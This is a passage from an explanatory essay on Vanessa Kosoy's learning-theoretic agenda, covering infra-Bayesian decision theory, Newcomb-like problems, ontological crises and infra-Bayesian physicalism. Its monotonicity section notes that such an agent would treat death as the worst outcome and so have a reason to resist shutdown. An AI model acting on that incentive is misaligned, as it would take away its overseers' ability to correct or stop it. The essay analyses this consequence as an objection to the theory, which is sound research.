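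Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, so it needs a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what. An agent's own data can determine part of the diagram. If the donor tosses a coin to decide where each net goes, she can learn from the field worker's reports how her choice affects what she observes. But the reports won't determine the arrows between things that she neither sees nor controls. Two diagrams that differ only in these arrows can be observationally equivalent and still lead causal decision theory to recommend different actions.

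Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. To apply it, an agent needs a joint distribution over actions and outcomes, which it can estimate by recording what followed each of its actions. But the record gives no outcome probabilities for an action the agent never takes. The recorded frequencies also depend on the policy the agent was following, so they may change when the policy does.

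Updateless decision theory recommends the policy that would have looked best before the agent observed anything. It represents the world as something like a computer program, in which the agent looks for copies of itself. Data constrain the observations the program produces, but not how it produces them. For example, a program with one copy of the agent and a program with a thousand copies can give every copy the same observations. The agent also can't run a complete program of a world that contains itself, because that program is at least as complex as the agent.

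A causal decision theorist can reply that people learn about hidden causes. Someone who has opened many sealed boxes knows that later choices don't change what is inside. The reply is fair, and Kosoy's argument allows causal diagrams. It counts only against assuming a whole diagram when the agent's evidence fits several.

Kosoy proposes treating the agent's options as basic. The agent believes it can take any action, and its hypotheses are about what it would observe after each one. Decision problems usually describe the situation as seen by an onlooker who knows more than the agent, so one has to ask which hypotheses the agent would learn if that description were true.

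### Newcomb's problem as the agent meets it

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very accurate predictor, Omega, has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since the choice can't change what is already in them, while evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, since doing so is good evidence that it holds the million.

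An agent that plays this game repeatedly sees only which boxes it took and how much money it got. If Omega foresees every choice, the agent gets $1 million each time it takes one box and $1,000 each time it takes two. This history fits both the hypothesis that one box pays $1 million and two boxes pay $1,000, and the onlooker's explanation that Omega predicted each choice. No policy could distinguish the two. The agent could still learn to take one box by following the trial policy from the donor's bandit problem.

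Learning goes differently if Omega knows how likely the agent is to take one box but can't foresee the result of the agent's coin toss. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) studies this version with $10 and $1 in place of the million and the thousand. Suppose Omega knows the agent's probability $p$ of one-boxing exactly and fills the opaque box with probability $p$.

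| $p$ | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 |

Two-boxing pays $1 more at every value of $p$. An agent that estimates the value of each action and shifts towards the better one will therefore end up two-boxing and earning $1 a round instead of $10. Its estimates are accurate at every stage, but they compare the actions under its current policy, and changing the policy changes the value of both.

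A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy here. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves that value-based learners of this kind can converge only to ratifiable policies. It also proves that a ratifiable policy always exists in the paper's setting, though in some problems learners normally can't converge to it.

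The agent could avoid the loss by testing whole policies. It might take one box 90% of the time for a thousand rounds, then 10% of the time for another thousand, and compare the totals. But an ordinary hypothesis describes how the world responds to actions, so it doesn't capture how Omega responds to the policy.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Omega is also too complex for the agent to model. If Omega can predict the agent, the agent can't fully predict Omega, because the agent could then work out Omega's prediction and do the opposite.

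Two learners in a repeated game face the same difficulty. Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem requires each player's beliefs to be compatible with what the other actually does, and John Nachbar proved in 2005 that this condition is hard to satisfy. His result covers a large class of two-player repeated games. Suppose the players learn to forecast play whenever each uses a strategy that the other anticipates. If the sets of anticipated strategies are also rich enough, neither player anticipates any of the other's best responses.

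In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose Ann plays a best response to her beliefs without randomising, and Ben anticipates her strategy. If the anticipated strategies are varied enough, Ann anticipates that Ben might play the opposite of her strategy, so that he shows the other side of the coin every round. If he does, each is using a strategy that the other anticipates, so Ann should learn to forecast his moves and start winning. But she loses every round, which is a contradiction. Ben therefore can't have anticipated her strategy.

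*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the relevant Bayes-optimal ones. The construction uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and that sometimes answers at random. When a policy randomises, no opposite policy can beat it every time. In an AXRP podcast interview, Kosoy calls this approach fragile because the agents must agree beforehand on an oracle and a type of prior.

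Infra-Bayesianism instead drops the requirement that some hypothesis describe the world completely. Alex Appel (Diffractor) and Kosoy presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In its simplest form, each hypothesis is a credal set that contains every probability distribution with a certain property. For example, the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0 contains all distributions under which those bits are certain to be 0, whatever they imply about the odd-numbered bits. An ordinary Bayesian would have to assign probabilities to the odd-numbered bits too.

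The agent has a prior over such hypotheses and averages over them in the usual way. Within each hypothesis it uses maximin, as if an adversary (Appel and Kosoy call him Murphy) picked the worst environment that the hypothesis allows. Its regret under a hypothesis $\Lambda$ is the shortfall from the best possible guarantee:

$$\max_{\pi'}\min_{\mu\in\Lambda}V_\mu(\pi',\gamma)\;-\;\min_{\mu\in\Lambda}V_\mu(\pi,\gamma)$$

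Learnability means the same as before, with this regret in place of the ordinary one.

Suppose the donor gets reports again and considers the hypothesis that the rate of use varies from month to month, for reasons she can't model, between 60% and 80% in the north and between 50% and 90% in the south. Sending nets north guarantees her 0.6 per net. She can achieve this without knowing the hypothesis in advance if she sends most nets to the region with the better average so far and tries the other less and less often. If the north never falls below 60%, she eventually averages at least about 0.6, because she switches whenever the south's average falls below the north's. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses this argument to prove that every class of such bandit hypotheses is learnable. Kosoy has proved the same for hypotheses with finitely many hidden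 states, provided that the agent can reach every state from every other whatever Murphy does.

### How worst cases lead to one-boxing

Maximin alone does not recommend one-boxing. If Murphy may fill or empty the opaque box as he likes, one box guarantees nothing and two boxes guarantee $1,000. The recommendation changes when the hypothesis includes the fact that Omega is never wrong. The construction has three steps:

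1. The hypothesis includes a hidden prediction, and Murphy may choose either one.
2. If the agent's action agrees with the prediction, the agent gets the corresponding payoff.
3. If the action contradicts the prediction, the agent enters a state of infinite utility, which Appel and Kosoy call Nirvana.

| Policy | Omega predicts one box | Omega predicts two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
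| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy never picks a wrong prediction, since that would send the agent to Nirvana, where its utility is infinite. The agent therefore evaluates each policy as if Omega had foreseen it, and takes one box. The agent can't refute the belief in Nirvana from its data, because Omega never makes the mistake that would lead there.

On AXRP, Kosoy gives a more natural reading of the third step, which otherwise looks like a trick. A wrong prediction is impossible under the hypothesis, so the set of distributions over what could follow it is empty, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention.

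*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses a milder version in which the probability of an impossible branch disappears. The paper expresses utility as a loss between 0 and 1, so a missing branch counts as a loss of zero, the best possible result. For its regret to vanish, an agent with this hypothesis in its class must converge to one-boxing in the repeated game.

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objected that this is really evidential decision theory with zero credence in worlds where Omega errs. The reply was that the two agree on Newcomb's problem but not on others, and XOR blackmail is one where they disagree. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cause $1 million in damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner sends a letter only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there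 are termites and the owner won't pay. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because once the letter has arrived, paying proves that the house has no termites.

An owner who always pays gets the letter in the 99% of cases without termites, and loses $990 + $10,000 = $10,990 on average. An owner who always refuses loses $10,000. The infra-Bayesian calculation gives these expected losses:

| Policy | Blackmailer predicts payment | Blackmailer predicts refusal | Worst case |
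|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,990 | $0 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The zero arises because a blackmailer who predicts refusal writes only when there are termites. The owner then pays, which contradicts the prediction, so that branch is excluded and its damage is not counted. The worst-case outcome is better if the owner refuses.

Causal decision theory also recommends refusing here, but it does badly in counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays averages $4,950 per round, while one that refuses averages nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. The infra-Bayesian agent pays because its worst-case expected payoff is $4,950 if it pays and $0 if it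 refuses.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple problems of this kind and tested it on Newcomb's problem with an imperfect Omega. If Omega's accuracy is $\alpha$, raising the chance of one-boxing from 0 to 1 raises the chance of a full box by $2\alpha-1$. This adds $10(2\alpha-1)$ to the expected payoff but gives up the $1$ in the other box, so one-boxing is better when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.55. The agent switched to one-boxing at that value. However, they gave it the payoffs and Omega's accuracy, so the experiment tested its decision rule and not its ability to learn.

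### Choices in situations that never occur

Kosoy at first claimed that agents of this kind solve all Newcomb-like problems, but a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent turned out to be an exception. Omega fills the second box with $1 million only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take that box alone. An agent that would do so gets the million, while one that would take both boxes always finds the second box empty and gets $1,000.

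Suppose the agent intends to take only the second box if it is full. Under the infra-Bayesian hypothesis, Murphy can still choose the prediction that the agent would take both, which leaves the box empty. The agent then never faces a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction. Murphy can do this against any policy, so the most the agent can guarantee itself is the $1,000 from taking both boxes when the second is empty. It therefore has no reason to prefer one plan for a full box over another. If it happens to plan on taking both, it will see empty boxes forever, so its own policy will keep it from seeing evidence against its hypothesis, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

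*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* identifies the condition that fails here, pseudocausality. A problem satisfies it if there is an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that any policy whose possible histories are all consistent with $\pi^*$ is also optimal. In the transparent problem, a policy that always takes both boxes produces only histories with an empty box. One of the optimal policies also takes both boxes when it sees an empty box, and differs only when the box is full. Yet always taking both boxes gets $1,000, while the optimal policy gets a million. When pseudocausality holds, policies that are optimal for the infra-Bayesian model as $\gamma$ approaches 1 are also optimal for the original problem.

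Reversing Omega's rule makes the problem solvable. Suppose Omega leaves the box empty only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. An agent that plans to take one box on seeing an empty box would refute this prediction if it ever saw one. Murphy therefore has to show the agent a full box, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

Noise also helps. If Omega fills the box by accident 1% of the time, an agent that plans to take only the full box will eventually refute the wrong prediction. The chance that it has not yet done so is 37% after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500. With enough rounds, planning to one-box becomes strictly better. The agent can supply the noise itself by sometimes acting at random, which learners often need to do anyway. Kosoy told AXRP that this works but seems "a little hacky".

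One could also accept the limit as a condition of fairness. Any agent will fail if Omega may punish it only for being the kind of agent it is, so decision theorists need some restriction on which problems count as fair. Kosoy requires that the world not punish an agent for what it would do in situations of probability zero. Someone who defends one-boxing in the transparent problem will find this too convenient, since the winning disposition there is easy to describe and adopt.

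### Which decision rules allow learning

Axioms such as Savage's justify decision rules by the consistency of preferences. Kosoy has proposed learnability as a different test. A decision rule assigns a score to each set of distributions over what the agent does and observes during $k$ consecutive steps, starting at a random time whose distribution the discount factor determines. The agent seeks the policy with the highest score. The rule passes the test for a class of hypotheses if the class is learnable when regret is defined as the shortfall from the best score.

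Maximin meets the learnability requirement on natural classes, including the finite-state one above, and so does Hurwicz's rule with any fixed weight on the best case. Rules under which a larger set never scores lower also seem to meet it, but Kosoy finds them uninteresting because they amount to assuming that nature cooperates.

A rule that adds two maximin scores for different rewards fails in general. Suppose a driver takes each of the donor's nets to one of two villages, and the donor can't predict which. In the worst case for each village, it gets nothing, so the two worst cases sum to zero, even though one village gets a net every time. A rule that adds a maximin score to an arbitrary rule favouring larger sets also fails in general. Hurwicz's rule, in which both parts use the same reward, is an exception.

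Kosoy left open whether any other continuous rules pass. If none do, learnability would be a new argument for maximin, though not a way to choose between maximin and Hurwicz's rule. Kosoy prefers the worst case because, unlike the best case, it gives a guarantee. If the world satisfies a hypothesis in a learnable class, the agent eventually gets at least the utility guaranteed under that hypothesis.

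Minimax regret does poorly by this standard. In a comment on *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, Kosoy notes that the closest thing to a learning theory for that rule is the theory of adversarial bandits. That theory's version of regret takes impractically many observations to control once the world has states.

The reward in this test is a function of actions and observations, so the test doesn't help a donor who has only receipts and must choose among the same rules for a utility she can't observe.

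### How much the guarantees are worth

A proof of learnability doesn't show how fast an agent learns. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds for a broad range of infra-Bayesian problems. They extended a theory by Foster and colleagues that measures the difficulty of a class by how much regret an agent must accept to gain information. The new bounds are slightly looser than the originals. Their algorithm forms beliefs somewhat like a prediction market, in which hypotheses gain or lose influence through bets, then chooses actions that balance guaranteed reward against exploration.

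Such bounds help only if some hypothesis in the class captures what matters, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* says the general guarantees are still "pretty weak". An example is the earlier policy that takes a harmful action for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1. Suppose each observation of 1 gives the agent a loss of 1 and each harmful action adds a loss of 0.1. If Murphy can produce 1s at will, he can inflict an average loss of 1 by always doing so, but only 0.6 by alternating to trigger the harmful action. If the hypothesis prevents him from producing 1s reliably, the pattern soon breaks by chance. The policy therefore has vanishing regret under every infra-Bayesian bandit hypothesis, yet it takes the harmful action forever in a world where the observations do alternate.

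A richer class removes some of these failures without describing the world in full. Suppose the observation is 1 when the step number is square-free (has no square factor above 1) and 0 otherwise. No finite-state model produces this sequence, and a classical learner restricted to such models can have a bad habit that the sequence triggers. An infra-Bayesian class can include the simple partial hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth observation is 0. Murphy can then show 1s at two-thirds of the steps, for a loss of 0.667. If he followed the square-free sequence instead, he would show 1s at only 61% of the steps, but triggering the bad habit would add 0.1, for a loss of 0.708. Because this loss is higher, Murphy would trigger the habit, so a policy with vanishing regret can't have it.

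The same essay describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. The rain then stops, and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. If its hypotheses don't account for this much good luck, its guarantee already holds by a margin, and it may touch the stove without violating any regret bound. Adding a hypothesis that limits the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove may not solve this. A limit on the average over any fixed number of steps can fail in a world with ever longer runs of good and bad luck, and a limit on the average over the agent's whole lifetime would make the hypothesis depend on $\gamma$, which the definition of learnability does not allow.

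Kosoy replied that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis favoured it, and that any learner must explore. With a rich enough prior, the agent can never rule out a hidden benefit to touching the stove. The essay's author answered that the agent in the story had finished exploring the stove, and that the weather shouldn't affect what it has learned. Kosoy then suggested a stronger requirement, that the agent converge to a policy that remains optimal under slight noise, but withdrew it. Two partial hypotheses can both be true of the same world, and there may be no policy optimal for both.

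The guarantees also have a drawback when the world is better than the worst case. Aryal and colleagues tested agents on two options with success rates of 30% and 70%. In risky worlds, the better option occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents needed a prior for it.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
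|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action with the highest expected reward. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the huge loss from a bad prior, but in mostly safe worlds it gave up almost all the benefit of the better option.

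### Reasoning in place of trials

These results all concern problems the agent meets many times. Demski agrees that one can often treat a decision problem as a repeated one, but doesn't want an agent to need a long training sequence for each specific problem. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can find good moves by thinking through possible games. Demski thinks a theory of rationality should explain how thinking can replace experience, and that logic is part of the explanation. He also points out that an agent may face its last Newcomb-like problem, with no future rounds to reward one-boxing.

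Kosoy answers that an agent must still learn the rules of chess from something, and that a problem without any history of learning may not be well posed. Kosoy's results concern the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, where no single round matters. This is a reasonable idealisation for a theory of learning, but it doesn't answer Demski's last-round case, because an agent facing its last problem isn't in that limit.

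For reasoning, Kosoy proposes connecting the agent to a computer that can run any program for a limited time. Suppose a few observations show that part of the world behaves like a certain short program, but the program is too slow to use when the agent has to act. The agent can spend its free time discovering that a longer program gives the same answers faster. Learning the longer program directly from the world would have taken a huge number of observations, so experience of running programs replaces those trials.

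Kosoy treats games between agents that can read each other's code in a similar way. Learners from a population would meet in random pairs, and each pair would play a single game. No pair needs to meet twice, but every agent gets repeated practice in reading code. Demski accepts that a method like this could work, but wants an account of the reasoning the agent would learn as well as a proof that its regret vanishes.

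### Updatelessness and learning

To pay in counterfactual mugging, an agent must give weight to what would have happened if the coin had landed tails. But a learner is supposed to set aside possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Appel and Kosoy show how an agent can update without losing track of the alternatives. In their example, a fair coin lands and the agent says "heads" or "tails". The agent could be in either of two environments, and it can't assign probabilities to them. In the first, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin landed heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and if the coin landed tails, it gets ½ whatever it says.

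Saying "tails" after tails is clearly best. The expected rewards of the two possible plans for heads are:

| Answer after heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should therefore plan to say "tails" in both cases. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent discards the other branch. Each answer now has a payoff of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan. Under Appel and Kosoy's update rule, the agent remembers the expected reward from the branch that didn't occur, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Adding these amounts gives the numbers in the table again, so the agent keeps to its plan. *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* develops this update together with the Nirvana construction.

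Demski saw a tension between this attitude and learning. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact that the agent doesn't know at first, such as whether a distant digit of π is even, and uses the same digit in every round. Before the agent learns the digit, always paying has an expected value of $4,950 per round. If the digit turns out to be one for which Omega asks for payment, a strictly updateless agent will pay $100 every round forever, even after learning that it will never receive the $10,000. Its average regret, compared with an agent that knew the digit from the start, never falls below $100.

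If Omega uses a new digit each time, and about half of the digits are even, always paying earns about $4,950 per round. No single digit then determines the agent's future, so the agent can learn that the policy is good and keep paying even when it knows the current digit.

Kosoy expects agents that learn about mathematics by running computations to stop paying if Omega reuses the same coin indefinitely, but to pay if it uses a new coin in each round or after every fixed number of rounds. A precise criterion would have to define what counts as a new coin. Two unrelated digits of π are different coins, but asking whether a digit is even and then whether the same digit is odd uses the same coin twice.

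## Utility defined over the physical world

The donor wants children to sleep under nets, but a fundamental theory of physics describes the world only in terms of particles or quantum fields. If she adopts such a theory as her model of the world, her utility function no longer applies to the model's states. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is the set of states or objects that a model uses to describe the world. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer work out which states are at the right temperature.

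An agent whose utility depends only on its own inputs avoids the crisis, because the inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects that the agent may manipulate. Instrumental rewards also avoid the crisis, because every model determines what each experiment would show. However, people who state their values in terms of one model still need a way to extend those values to other models.

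### Carrying a utility function to a new model

De Blanc considers models with finitely many hidden states, like the POMDPs of earlier sections. He looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state $s$ is then the expected utility of the old states that match it:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

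The map should depend only on how the two models behave and not on the names of their states. To find it, he also introduces a map $\psi$ in the other direction and chooses the pair so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. For example, one can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction. The quantity to minimise is the total error

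$$\sum_a\Bigl[D(T_1^a\,\|\,\psi T_0^a\phi)+D(T_0^a\,\|\,\phi T_1^a\psi)\Bigr]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

where $T^a$ contains the transition probabilities after action $a$, $A$ contains the observation probabilities, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another, summed over states. (The printed formula has an extra map in the last two terms, which makes the dimensions of the matrices inconsistent. The version here follows his description in words.)

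In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten computer searches matched the cells of the two corridors as follows. The last row adds a second goal to show what happens to a preference about the middle of the corridor.

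| Cell in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching cell in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was the old third cell | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as one would expect. A goal about the old third cell becomes less definite, because the new middle cell partly resembles it. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's actions, observations and time steps stay the same.

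In Kosoy's POMDP with the blank observation, matching states by behaviour alone leaves the agent with nothing to learn. Suppose the agent's utility is defined in the model $T_+$, where $a_+$ leads to the good state. The model $T_-$ is identical except that the two states have swapped names. Since the method ignores names, under both hypotheses it assigns a utility of 1 to whichever state $a_+$ leads to, so the agent should always take $a_+$. This would be reasonable if the names were arbitrary. But for a donor who sees only receipts, it would mean that a net sent north counts as protecting a child even if northern families leave it in a warehouse.

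### Whether an experiment can measure the translated reward

Kosoy sees no reason why de Blanc's method should produce an instrumental reward. Such a reward must be affine. So if a new state responded to every experiment exactly like an even lottery between the two ends of the corridor, an agent that wants to be at the right end would have to value the new state at ½. De Blanc's criterion doesn't enforce this, because it only minimises the total error of the simulations.

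Kosoy suggests starting from the instrumental states that the old model can describe and extending the reward from them to all the others. For example, suppose the donor once thought that the nets in her two villages were always either both in use, which she valued at 1, or both unused, which she valued at 0. She then learns that the villages can differ. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ again the chances of a good report from the north and the south, every affine extension of her old values has the form

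$$R=c\,p_1+(1-c)\,p_2$$

Her old values don't determine $c$. Kosoy suggests, among other options, choosing the extension whose linear part has the smallest norm, roughly the one that changes least from state to state. But if the distance between two states is the largest difference that a single inspection could reveal, every $c$ from 0 to 1 gives the same norm. Kosoy warns that this rule usually won't select a unique extension.

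Another suggestion is to choose the extension described by the shortest program that runs the experiment and scores it. Inspecting only one village is simpler than tossing a coin to choose between two, so this rule might make the donor indifferent to one of the villages. Averaging over possible extensions, with more weight on simpler ones, would give $c = \tfrac{1}{2}$ if the villages were equally easy to describe. Kosoy left the choice among these rules to future work.

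### Beliefs about physics and computations

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel avoid translating between models by defining utility over computations. They first consider attaching to every physical theory a rule that translates its states into the things the agent values, but such a rule makes strange hypotheses easy to state. For example, "all the paperclips are red" is extremely complicated to state in terms of particles. Once a hypothesis includes a translation into paperclips, it takes few extra words to add that a constant of nature doubles whenever all of them are red. An agent that favours simple hypotheses would have to take this possibility seriously.

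The same thing happens with observations. An ordinary learning agent needs "bridge rules" that translate physics into what its sensors detect. These rules make it simple to describe a change in the laws of physics that occurs when every camera pixel goes black. The agent might then worry that throwing a towel over its camera would change the laws of physics.

In place of these rules, a hypothesis in their theory is a joint belief about physics and about the outputs of programs. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of "computational universes", each of which assigns an output to every program under consideration. Let $\Phi$ be the set of possible physical histories, which can be different for each hypothesis. The agent's belief is a set of distributions over $\Gamma\times\Phi$, much like the credal sets of infra-Bayesianism. (The probabilities may add up to less than 1.)

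Suppose a computer runs a program whose output is 0 or 1, and a lamp turns red for 0 and green for 1. The agent doesn't know the output and assigns it no probability, but it believes that the lamp's colour depends on the output. An operation called the bridge transform uses such dependencies to determine which programs the universe runs. It compares how the physical world would look if the output were 0 with how it would look if the output were 1. If the world could never look the same in both cases, the universe is running the program. If the probabilities of how the world would look are the same in both cases, there is no sign that the universe is running it.

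There are also intermediate cases. Suppose the lamp is faulty and is red with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.3 if the output is 1. The two distributions share 0.3 of their probability on red and 0.1 on green. By a theorem of Kosoy and Appel, the probability that the universe isn't running the program is at most the sum of these, 0.4.

In general, the transform adds a set $\alpha\subseteq\Gamma$ to each pair of a computational universe $y$ and a physical history $x$. This set contains the computational universes that the physical facts leave open. If all of them agree that 7 × 9 is 63, then something in the universe has computed 7 × 9. If some of them give 16 and others 42, then nothing in the universe depends on the answer. A distribution over triples $(y,\alpha,x)$ belongs to the transformed belief if it meets two conditions:

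- The true outputs are always among those left open, so $y\in\alpha$.
- For every function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to itself, replace $y$ by $s(y)$, discard the cases where $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$, and ignore $\alpha$ in the rest. The result must belong to the original belief.

The second condition allows any change to the outputs that is consistent with the physical facts. The agent therefore can't give each output an ordinary, definite probability. If it did, the transform would treat every program as running, whatever the physical world looked like.

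The agent uses the same test to find itself. Kosoy gives an example in Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The agent's source code is a program that takes a history of observations as input and outputs an action. Suppose the physical world would be different if this program raised its left hand instead of its right on seeing a red room. Then the universe is running the program with that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The number of copies of the program doesn't matter, because the test only determines whether the universe runs it at all.

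### Valuing computations

In this theory, utility is a function $u(y,\alpha)$ of what programs output and which programs the universe runs. Every hypothesis uses the same $\Gamma$, even if one is about tennis balls and another about quantum fields, so the utility function can stay the same when the physics changes. A selfish agent can value its own source code running with pleasant inputs. The donor can value the computations that make up a healthy child's life, whether or not she observes the child.

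An agent that wants paperclips or diamonds needs a theory of physics that defines them. It then values computations that simulate a world governed by that theory and containing many of these objects. Kosoy and Appel say that no single theory is the right one to use. For example, chemistry and quantum mechanics might agree on what counts as a diamond in our universe but disagree elsewhere. Kosoy and Appel leave open how to proceed if the chosen theory is itself random.

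A drawback of this approach is that the agent can't distinguish a thing from a simulation of it. If a data centre ran a perfect simulation of a healthy child, the donor would have to value it as much as a healthy child in a village. Kosoy tells Filan that people may object to this, or may find it liberating because it no longer matters whether we live in a simulation.

Kosoy and Appel prove several properties of the bridge transform for finite sets. For example, a more precise hypothesis always leads to more precise conclusions about which programs run. They also prove that if the world has a boundary between agent and environment, a selfish physicalist agent evaluates policies just as an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent would. This result assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't simulate itself in situations that never occur.

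### The monotonicity principle

The original theory also restricts what an agent can value through the monotonicity principle, which says that running more programs can never make an outcome worse. The restriction arises because an agent can never be sure it has the most detailed description of the universe. Something smaller than quantum fields might be running programs that the agent's present theory doesn't include. Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform always allows for this possibility, so the agent may be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. Since the agent also plans for the worst case, it must assume that any program it dislikes is running.

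Suppose one program is a happy life, worth 1, and another is a life of constant pain, worth −1. The agent acts on the lowest utility that is possible given the programs it is sure about:

| Lives that are certainly running | Intended utility | Utility the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1 |
| Only the happy life | 1 | 0 |
| Only the painful life | −1 | −1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Preventing the painful life moves the agent from the third row to the first. The intended utility rises by 1, but the agent gains nothing, because it assumes that the painful life may be running somewhere anyway. Most people would prefer an empty world to one containing only misery, but a monotonic agent can't have this preference.

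The principle has other strange consequences. Death must be the worst outcome for a selfish agent, so the agent has a reason to resist being shut down. Extra copies of the agent can never make it worse off, even if the copies suffer.

Kosoy and Appel offer four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility. First, perhaps perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans aren't such agents, so human values need a different theory. Second, the formalism may be wrong. Third, an agent can never be certain that death is the end, and if it gives some probability to an afterlife, it may rank death above the worst things that could happen to it. Fourth, one could accept the principle and its consequences. The third response explains an apparent preference by changing the agent's beliefs, so a person's wish to avoid a terrible life would depend on doubts about whether death is final.

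They also argue that an AI system that followed the principle might not do much harm in practice. It would choose wrongly between destroying everything and an even worse future, but something must already have gone badly wrong if those are the only options. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some bad, although it would usually have no incentive to do so. They acknowledge that they may have missed other dangers.

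About a year later, Kosoy still considered the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and every known answer to it required accepting something philosophically strange. Even so, Kosoy still thought the theory was the best guess about how an agent should reason about the universe it is part of.

### A version without monotonicity

Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, presents a modified bridge transform and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. The new transform first keeps only the possibilities where physics reveals as little as possible about the outputs of programs, then adds whatever is needed to make the belief consistent. An agent can now be certain that a program isn't running, so in the example above it would see a benefit in preventing the painful life.

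Ogren proves that the new transform can produce every belief about running programs that meets the theory's consistency conditions, including beliefs that violate monotonicity. However, the new transform loses the property that more information only rules possibilities out. Suppose there is one program with two possible outputs, and only one possible physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the output is certain that the universe isn't running the program. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, it becomes certain that the universe is running the program. Under the original transform, the agent starts with both possibilities open.

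Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in their original essay and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Ogren doesn't settle whether it does, and describes the lack of a theory of learning as the biggest remaining gap. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the solution to monotonicity "seemingly satisfactory". The solution removes the restriction on values, but nobody has shown that an agent can learn well with the new transform.

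### Learning about computations instead of physics

Kosoy argues that an agent can't learn hypotheses about the physical universe in general, because the universe contains traps. But it can learn the outputs of programs that eventually halt by running them, which usually does no lasting damage. This is enough for the agent to plan well by the standard of its own prior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes writing the prior about the physical world as a program, so that questions about the best plan become questions about computations.

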